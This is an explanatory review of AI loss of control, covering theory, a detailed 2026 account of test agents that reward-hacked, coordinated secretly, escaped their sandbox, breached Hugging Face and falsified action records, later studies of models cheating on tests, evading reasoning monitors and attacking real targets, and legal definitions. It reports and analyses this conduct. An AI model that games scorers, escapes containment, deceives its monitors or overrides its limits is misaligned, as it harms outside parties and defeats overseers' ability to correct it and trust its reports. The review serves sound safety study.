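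A designer can avoid the theorems' conclusions by building an agent that violates one of their conditions. Thornley initially found no condition that a useful agent could clearly violate and whose violation would clearly help. One candidate is the condition that preferences are complete, which *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for giving up. An agent with incomplete preferences might have no preference between shutting down today and shutting down next week, even if either option were slightly improved. It would then have no reason to give up even something small for the extra week.

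It is also unclear how well any of this describes generative AI. Neth concedes that nothing in the design of today's models obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected value. *The Veto Variable* describes a more direct approach, which it attributes to Christiano. Developers would reward deference in training and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown, hoping that willingness to accept correction becomes a stable trait. This could work without the robot's delicate calculation, but the trained behaviour might not carry over to new situations, as with Claude 4 in the blackmail scenarios.

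### The argument from computability

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that nobody could guarantee that a superintelligent machine would stay contained, even with flawless safety rules. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a version in 2021, and people often cite the paper as a proof that the control problem has no solution.

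The argument starts from the halting problem. Some computer programs finish and others run forever. In the 1930s Turing proved that no single procedure can correctly determine which will happen for every possible program and input. If there were such a procedure, someone could write a program that ran the procedure on itself and then did the opposite of what it predicted.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem:

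1. Suppose there is a harm-checker. Given any program and any input, it always finishes, and it correctly answers whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any harmless program, such as one that searches for a number with some unusual property. Write a new program that runs the search in isolation and then, if the search ever ends, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if the search ends, and harms nobody if the search runs forever.
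4. The harm-checker's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether the search ends.
5. The same construction works for every program and input, so the harm-checker would solve the halting problem. Nobody can do that, so the harm-checker cannot exist.

Containing a machine can be defined as stopping it whenever it would do harm and letting it run otherwise. This requires a way to check whether the machine would do harm. If a superintelligent machine could run any program, the check would have to work for every program, including the hard ones.

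The proof is valid, but it concerns all possible programs, and nobody has to control all of them. A related result, Rice's theorem, implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it accepts exactly one password. Programmers can still write a particular password checker and prove that it accepts exactly one. In the same way, designers can look for particular AI systems whose behaviour they can assure, and build only those.

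A gatekeeper can also refuse to run any program it isn't sure is harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this option by requiring that every harmless program be allowed to run, but no theorem rules out a gatekeeper that blocks all harmful programs and some harmless ones. The difficulty is allowing enough programs to run for the machine to be worth having.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" acknowledges that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, is already used in fields such as train scheduling. It argues that the method works only for restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligent machine would take in the state of the world and work on problems like epidemics and poverty. This objection is serious, but it doesn't depend on the halting problem, as the paper's main argument does. Nobody has a formal definition of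 harm to people, or a model of the world exact enough to support proofs about it. Developers also train generative models without designing them to be provable. Research could reduce these obstacles, but it could not remove the mathematical limit set by the halting problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues also observe that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are right to feel safe. They doubt that this confidence would extend to a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it is a judgement about risk and does not follow from computability theory.

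### Yampolskiy's case against full control

Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people cannot have both complete control of an advanced AI system and complete safety. He distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop.

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway |
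| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder |
| Aligned | Works out that the passenger probably needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and drives to the gym, because the passenger would benefit from a workout |

As control moves from explicit to delegated, the car protects the passenger better against bad orders, but the passenger has less say. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses this scheme to define loss of control as a failure of implicit or aligned control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system.

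Yampolskiy tries to prove that each kind of control fails. He uses a paradox to argue against explicit control. If a machine is given the order "Disobey!", it disobeys by obeying and obeys by disobeying, so no machine can follow every order.

A machine cannot carry out a self-contradictory order, but neither could a human assistant, and people lose nothing they could have wanted. A well-designed machine would report that the order makes no sense. People need orders such as "stop" and "undo that" to work, and those contain no contradiction.

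Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control is better. Some theorists have proposed that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. He replies that it would then be serving those imagined people, whose values might be unacceptable to real people. This is a good reason not to hand over all decisions. He says implicit and aligned control are compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control, but passengers accept the same compromise with a taxi driver.

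Yampolskiy's argument depends largely on his standard of 100 percent certainty. He defends it by saying that when human survival is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". There is some support for this, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year adds up to almost 10 percent over a century. But a 1 in a million chance would be far better, and a proof that the risk cannot be zero does not help anyone tell which risk they face. Yampolskiy accepts that a simple tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable, but he does not identify the point between that program and a superintelligence at which control becomes inadequate.

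He also draws on cybernetics, where W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a regulator needs a range of responses to match the range of disturbances it must handle. People who have a few slow responses therefore cannot finely steer a system that can do thousands of things quickly. They might still be able to stop it, because that takes only one response that works in every case, such as an off switch that the system has not disabled.

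Yampolskiy quotes several people who disagree with him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his pessimism about AI, objects that calling safe AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible design, so one counterexample would refute it. Christiano thinks the failure to solve the problem so far is weak evidence that it has no solution. He adds that a proof of impossibility would be useful, because nobody wants to build an unaligned system and a proof would make it easier for everyone to agree not to. Yampolskiy's best reply is that nobody has proved the problem solvable either, though developers building toward superintelligence are betting that it is.

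### How much control should people want?

Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, disputes the assumption in most of this literature that more control is better. He argues that control has several dimensions, including whether a thing follows a person's instructions or values, how well the person understands it, and whether they can monitor it, intervene and stop it. Different people may have different kinds of control. For instance, a customer can give a chatbot instructions, but only its developer can retrain it, and nobody fully understands it.

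The value of control depends on what people are controlling. Many philosophers regard self-control as good in itself, while most people think complete control over another person is inherently wrong. If an AI system is in effect an extension of the organisation using it, then a hospital or an army unit that controls its system is exercising a kind of self-control. If the system is a person, or represents one, complete control starts to look like slavery, but giving up control may be dangerous. Nyholm calls this the control dilemma. He doubts that robots will become persons and worries more about what humanlike robots symbolise, so he advises against building them without a very strong reason.

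Vacek (2023), in a reply to Nyholm mentioned by Chin and colleagues, suggests that people should want considerable but limited control. Complete control would defeat the purpose of a capable system, since a person who had to decide its every step might as well do the work. Considerable control over other people is also often acceptable, as when employers direct their staff or parents direct their children within the limits of those roles.

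Employment is a good comparison for directing an AI system but a poor one for correcting or stopping it, which are also part of the control problem. An employer may dismiss a worker but may not rewrite her values or end her life. If AI systems had interests that mattered morally, people would need a separate justification for such powers, perhaps the protection of others. If they have no such interests, the dilemma is only symbolic, which seems a weak reason to give up the ability to shut them down.

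### What theory leaves undecided

In the off-switch game, whether a machine defers to its overseer depends on a few quantities, such as the machine's confidence and the overseer's error rate, but the game doesn't give their values for any real model. Researchers could measure some of them. For example, they could test overseers on proposals whose merits are already known and see how fast the error rate rises as the proposals come from more capable systems. It would be harder to find out whether a model's confidence about what people want is justified, especially in situations unlike its training.

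Theory does not settle whether a system can be both capable enough to do what people want from a superintelligence and restricted enough for anyone to assure its behaviour. The impossibility proofs do not rule out such a system, but nobody has shown how to build one.

Tests on current systems cannot settle whether people can control a system more capable than they are. Uuk and colleagues note that the dynamics theorists fear may appear only in systems more capable than any yet tested, so weak experimental evidence for them does not refute the theory. But a theorem about ideal agents does not show that any trained model is one. Even if control is possible in principle, developers might build systems that need it before anyone knows how to control them.

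## What have AI systems done against their developers' intentions so far?

Until 2026, most of the evidence that AI systems would act against their developers' wishes came from staged tests. In 2025 researchers reported models that blackmailed a fictional engineer or interfered with their own shutdown. TIME described another 2025 test in which Palisade Research had models play chess against a program they could not beat, and OpenAI's o1-preview edited the file that recorded the pieces' positions. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer, both companies stressed that such artificial tests did not necessarily reflect behaviour in real use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

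In July 2026 agents in one of OpenAI's own tests broke out of it and attacked another company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into computer systems. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but all of them could install software from the same internal server.

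Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 were 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of the tasks that agents went on to discuss with each other.

On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave messages on a shared server, and asked for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined this message board, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed these events in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They were working for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

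The agents needed only four hours to find a cheat that worked on every task, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary. They had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so an agent could produce the correct flag without attacking anything. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents therefore spent the next few days trying to make a cheat look legitimate. They tried to swap the software they were supposed to attack for an easier version, find out how the scorer worked, and falsify the records of their actions. One agent coordinated much of this and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

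The agents targeted Hugging Face to look for other people's ExploitGym runs, which might contain clues about the scorer. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. The next day agents began running their own commands on the company's servers, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Some agents copied private data into a public dataset.

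Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports that the agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, though OpenAI found nothing there as severe as the Hugging Face breach.

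None of this improved any agent's score. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents were trying to defeat, so they could have passed with the flags they had worked out on the first night.

### The warnings that OpenAI missed

There was at least one message board before the one in July. OpenAI's two accounts describe more than two months of activity, and people noticed parts of it several times.

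| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for each other on the shared server during training | |
| 26 May | Used the server to reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | An alert led responders to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
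| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | The security team took the server offline and repaired it, which also wiped the message board |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 13–19 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | On 19 July an alert started the investigation that uncovered the attack |

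In late June, responders knew that agents were using the server as a message board. A week later, the leaders handling the server failure did not know that the board existed or why it mattered, so OpenAI treated the failure as an ordinary security problem and restarted the tests. In Wiener's terms, OpenAI had the power to intervene at any point in those weeks, and some staff had much of the information, but that information did not reach the people who needed it.

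Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI knew that its own AI was carrying it out. It used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would normally take days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. When the company announced the breach on 16 July, it had reported the attack to law enforcement but still did not know which model was responsible.

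OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI named itself publicly on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

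OpenAI took more than a week to shut everything down. It began stopping the ExploitGym runs shortly after the alert, and in the first hours of 20 July it removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible, but six days later they shut down one more version that was still running. Agents based on a different internal model had also found material left by the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access, so removing the first model alone would not have been enough.

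OpenAI says that precautions it already used elsewhere would have made a large difference. It has a monitor that reads models' written reasoning, but it was not running the monitor on these tests. It says the version in use by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI also built a new test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the attack rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Both figures come from the company whose safeguards failed, and it produced them after it knew what to look for, but they give some support to the view that the incident was mainly a corporate failure. However, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents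 as agents become more capable.

### Why the agents took part

About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Wijk and colleagues understood that the research model was neither trained only to be helpful nor built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. This matters because laboratory studies of misalignment often use models that researchers have deliberately made to behave worse, such as Hacker-Opus.

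OpenAI says the main motive was ordinary cheating, with agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to understand the scorer, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Either way, this was reward hacking. Unusually, the agents went to great trouble over a check that did not exist, so the rewards in that test cannot explain their persistence. They had presumably learned in training to care about what a grader might be looking for. OpenAI did find that similar probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that the training then reinforced it.

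The agents often knew they were doing something wrong. Some refused to take part and left the board, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. OpenAI has since begun training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

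Other agents put their own tasks at risk for the group. Some deliberately crashed the software they were supposed to attack to see whether an easier version would load in its place, although they would almost certainly fail if it did not. These agents do not seem to have been pursuing only their own scores. Some already expected the scorer to disqualify them for having seen the flag, but Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help "peers". OpenAI thinks that the unauthorised communication came from training in which it had allowed agents to work together, and that the habit carried over to settings where it had not.

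Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack started, more than 90 percent quickly joined the attack. That is alarming, but OpenAI's agents in general would not attack a company at that rate. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board. Those that did had usually found it while looking for a way to cheat, and they then read thousands of messages from other agents looking for ways to cheat.

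The agents also tampered with evidence. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7 percent, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious trials of the technique. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, and they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. In one of the worst exceptions, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description.

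These findings call for some caution. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, which excluded the events in May and the later attack on its own systems, and it could redact non-public information from the report. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, far too much for three people to read, so they relied for most of the analysis on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and say they cannot rule out that it misled them. They still stand by their main conclusions, and much of their account agrees with OpenAI's, though OpenAI's drew partly on their work.

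### Goal, capability and environment

In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, published an assessment of the incident. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, said in the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), that researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, was able to pursue that goal and worked in an environment that did not stop it. He said all three conditions had now come together in a real system.

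In this case the agents' goal was to satisfy the scorer by any means. Their capabilities included finding previously unreported flaws in widely used software. Their environment was a set of sandboxes that shared a server, and no monitor read their reasoning.

Removing any one of the three factors (the capability, the goal or the environment) would probably have prevented the attack. The environment was the quickest for OpenAI to change, so in July it cut the sandboxes off from the internet and blocked the test. This worked, but it did not address how training had produced the goal, and developers keep increasing the capability. The panel therefore concluded that stopping this incident does not ensure control over more capable agents. Its summary of the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The panel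 also declined to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

Besides repairing the environment, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for a time, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It now trains agents to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. It also requires monitoring the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, on-call staff let the test continue after finding the message board.

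### How good is the experimental evidence?

The incident involved one company and mainly one model. Uuk and colleagues assessed the wider research by grading 19 studies of properties that an AI system might need to escape human control. They used three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is supposed to, such as real deception rather than a memorised script. Content validity is whether it covers the whole property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

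Three of the researchers separately rated each study as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient on each kind of validity, and settled disagreements by majority vote. They classed a study's evidence as speculative if it received even one "insufficient" rating. If the ratings were mostly doubtful, they classed the finding as "weakly plausible", or "weakly implausible" if the study pointed against the property. They then combined the studies of each property.

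| Property | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, but often with artificial prompts |
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible | Two studies agree, but the rates are low |
| Agency, persuasion, self-preservation, and learning a goal that carries over wrongly | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow experiments, or both |
| Autonomous replication (a system copying itself to other computers) | Speculative | Two studies disagree |
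| Situational awareness (a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible | The strongest study points against it |

They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. This grades the strength of the evidence and does not mean that loss of control is unlikely. Suppose a very realistic study finds that a model deceives its users once in 100,000 conversations, and a contrived study finds deception in half of all runs. The realistic study is better evidence of a tendency to deceive, although it found a much lower rate. A weak grade is therefore compatible with either a high or a low risk.

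The studies were weakest on external validity, on which none scored highly. Uuk and colleagues suggest this may never change for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic experiment would be irresponsible. To find out whether a model would copy itself across the internet, for example, researchers would have to give it the chance. The 19 studies also probably lean towards positive findings, because Uuk and colleagues chose them partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones.

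They assessed only systems available up to mid-2025, so their verdict does not cover the models in the Hugging Face incident. One of their doubts about reward hacking was whether it would emerge under natural conditions. The incident is some evidence that it does, since nobody set out to provoke an attack and the victim was a real company. But the agents were still taking a test, with safeguards turned down and many impossible tasks, which is not how most people use AI.

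### How often do newer models cheat?

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from running five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time. One model, given a task that AISI had set up wrongly, wrote a program on an outside service and used it to try to get into AISI's systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

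More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI concluded that cheating depends more on how a developer trains and aligns a model than on how capable the model is. AISI says the automated monitor it used to find cheating may have missed some, so its figures are minimums.

Gray Swan's December figures fit that conclusion because cheating rates differed so much among models on sale at the same time. Across its 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8 percent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company. OpenAI had the lowest rate less than five months after the Hugging Face attack, which is some evidence that its changes to training have worked, though Gray Swan did not test what caused the improvement.

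A model that rarely cheats can still be unsafe in other ways. Gray Swan also measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attacks succeeding in 2.3 and 2.5 percent of cases, while attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded in 94.3 percent. Open-weight models were among the worst for cheating and generally easier to manipulate, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Developers cannot recall open-weight models if a fault turns up later. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings, though it developed 12 of the tests with Nvidia.

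Cheating rates from different testers are hard to compare because each tester uses its own tasks and its own definition of cheating. NIST warns that its figures for cheating in evaluations reflect what its detection tool found and are not absolute claims about any model.

### Are models becoming harder to monitor?

Investigators could understand the Hugging Face attack largely because the agents had written out their reasoning. Developers also use this kind of record to catch cheating by models. The record is useful only while models write down what affects their decisions and do not adjust what they write for whoever is reading.

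Early in 2026, monitoring models' reasoning looked fairly secure. OpenAI and several universities told 13 models to change how their reasoning appeared, for example by avoiding certain words, and the models succeeded in only 0.1 to 15.4 percent of cases, according to Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. GPT-6 Astra is much better at this. For reasoning of moderate length, it followed such instructions 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI documentation cited in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. When Astra knew that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. In some of its successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning at all.

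According to the same documentation, Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. Astra may have behaved better, or the monitor may have caught less of what it did. These explanations are hard to separate when a model's behaviour and how much of it the monitor can see change together.

Monitors can also be misled by what they read. In a British simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions and missed 19 percent of those that contained a violation. When it was also given the full reasoning, it missed 51 percent, as Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports. OpenAI's documentation does not explain the difference or give the number of records compared. The monitor may have overlooked actions it would otherwise have questioned because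 the reasoning included a plausible justification. Another possibility, according to AISI, is that models from the same family have similar blind spots. Other researchers have found cases in which reading the reasoning helped, so this result is a reason for developers to use it carefully rather than discard it.

In November, OpenAI published a study of the change from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to Inc. Russia, newer models increasingly solve hard problems without detailed written steps, partly because they are more capable, but also because of design choices, training methods and the wish to save computing power. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but costs more to run, so developers could keep some visibility into their models' reasoning if they were willing to pay for it. OpenAI also cautions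 that a model's ability to change its reasoning does not prove that it intends to deceive. In some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor.

In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace monitoring the models' visible reasoning.

Models may also behave differently when they think they are being tested. OpenAI measured how often six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real coding sessions it examined. Uuk and colleagues judged situational awareness weakly implausible based on evidence from older models, and these figures are a reason to revisit that judgment, at least for awareness of tests. They also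 make a low cheating rate harder to interpret, since a model might cheat less when it suspects a test. OpenAI's results on warnings do not clearly support that possibility, because some models respected warnings more often in real use.

### What tests and incidents can each establish

Laboratory tests can show what causes a behaviour, because researchers can change one condition and keep the rest the same. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra this way in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Astra went beyond its instructions and completed an attack on outside software projects in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate fell substantially when the researchers told it that anything not specifically listed was out of bounds. Researchers can calculate these rates because they know the number of runs, but the tests don't show how often ordinary users will put a model in a similar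 situation.

A real incident can show that something is possible outside a laboratory, under the security a company actually had. Since July it has been clear that AI agents can coordinate an attack on a real company without a person telling them to. But incidents can't show how often such behavior occurs, because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. OpenAI didn't learn how much its agents had been communicating in May until it investigated in July. A company that reports no incidents may have well-behaved models or poor monitoring. The cause of a single incident is also hard to identify, as the disagreement over the agents' motives shows.

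Researchers can sometimes replay a real incident in a laboratory. In August 2026, AISI caught agents that were running Anthropic's Mythos 5 and had acted against real people during a cybersecurity test. The agents had submitted malicious code to an outside project, then created fake accounts to pressure a person to approve it. They did no real harm. The obvious innocent explanation was that the model had mistaken a real target for part of the test.

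AISI checked this by giving Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done so far and letting it continue. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often. When asked, it agreed that attacking the target would be harmful, then attacked anyway. It often justified this by concluding that the target was simulated, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. AISI called the pattern motivated reasoning, because an honest mistake would probably have become less common as the evidence against it grew. Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

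## What do laws and official reports mean by "loss of control"?

California officials first said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold in the state's AI safety law, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the same attack, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to the company's "loss of control".

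Both statements can be true, because the safety law requires loss of control to be reported only when it has killed or injured someone. Some official texts define loss of control much more broadly, and others define it so narrowly that no event in history would qualify.

### The official definitions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) compared definitions from governments and researchers and found no common meaning. Much of the disagreement is about whether people can get control back.

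The International AI Safety Report is a scientific review commissioned by the countries at the Bletchley summit in Britain. In the 2025 edition, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, loss of control means that nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer and there is "no clear path to regaining control". Chin and colleagues similarly summarise the definition in the current edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), as AI systems operating outside human control.

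The Singapore Consensus, an international list of research priorities, used nearly the same words in 2025 but applied them to "advanced AI systems such as AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. That year, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai signed a statement that describes systems outside anyone's control that pose "catastrophic and existential risks", but leaves out the path to regaining control.

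The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers follow the AI Act, covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It does not mention permanence or catastrophe. In 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

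"Reliably" makes these two definitions very broad, since an operator who can stop a system nine times out of ten cannot reliably stop it. Stix and colleagues point out that the EU wording arguably covers things that already happen, such as a model cheating on a test. They also mention a coding agent that wiped a company's database after being explicitly told not to change anything. Neither case fits the AI Safety Report's definition, because people could easily regain control.

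The longest definition is in a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, including breaking an operator's rules, going beyond the intended scope and subverting shutdown mechanisms. The last item is behaving unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity". The more natural reading is that this phrase limits only the last item, in which case Claude Sonnet 3.7 caused a loss of control when it edited a test contrary to instructions. If the phrase limits the whole list, very little has qualified so far.

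China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first issued in 2024, describes loss of control by example. It warns that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from people.

| Text | Must control be lost for good? | How severe must the harm be? | Is superhuman ability required? | Duty for developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
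| International AI Safety Report (2025 wording) | Nearly: no clear way back | No minimum | No | None |
| EU Code of Practice | No | No minimum | No | Assess and reduce the risk, and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | No | Death or injury, for a report | No, but only the largest models count | Publish a safety framework and report incidents |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | None, on the natural reading | No | Not yet law; the Department of Energy would assess the likelihood |
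| Singapore Consensus (2025 wording) | Nearly: no clear way back | No minimum | No, though AGI is its example | None |
| Shanghai statement | Not stated | Catastrophic or existential risk | No | None |
| UN panel's brief | No | No minimum | No | None |
| China's framework | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Guidance only |

None of these texts requires superhuman ability for loss of control. Stix and colleagues found papers that tie it to AI more intelligent than people or to superintelligence, but Russell required only a "sufficiently capable machine".

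The strictest definitions of loss of control come from documents that impose no duties, so they did not have to specify when a company must act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) remains a research agenda and explains that it is not a policy document. It treats behaviour that undermines control as an early warning of losing it. The UN panel reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity but made no recommendations.

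### What California requires

California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice both set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places its heavier duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it.

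Developers have to plan for "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
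- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

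In California, a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The developer has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California expects a developer to prepare for a model escaping the developer's control inside the company, but the developer will often have nothing to report if the model escapes and hurts nobody.

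One other provision comes close to covering the Hugging Face attack. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke deception are exempt. The agents falsified records of their actions during a test of hacking, not deception, so the exemption probably doesn't apply. But they were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could argue over whether a scorer is part of a developer's controls and whether a few small forgeries demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

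### Three degrees of lost control

Stix and colleagues suggest grading events by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which involves both stopping the AI system from acting further and halting whatever it has already set in motion. For example, if an AI system had helped to release a virus, switching the system off would not stop the infections.

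A *deviation*, the lowest degree, causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict loss of control* is as severe and permanent as possible, and the usual example is human extinction.

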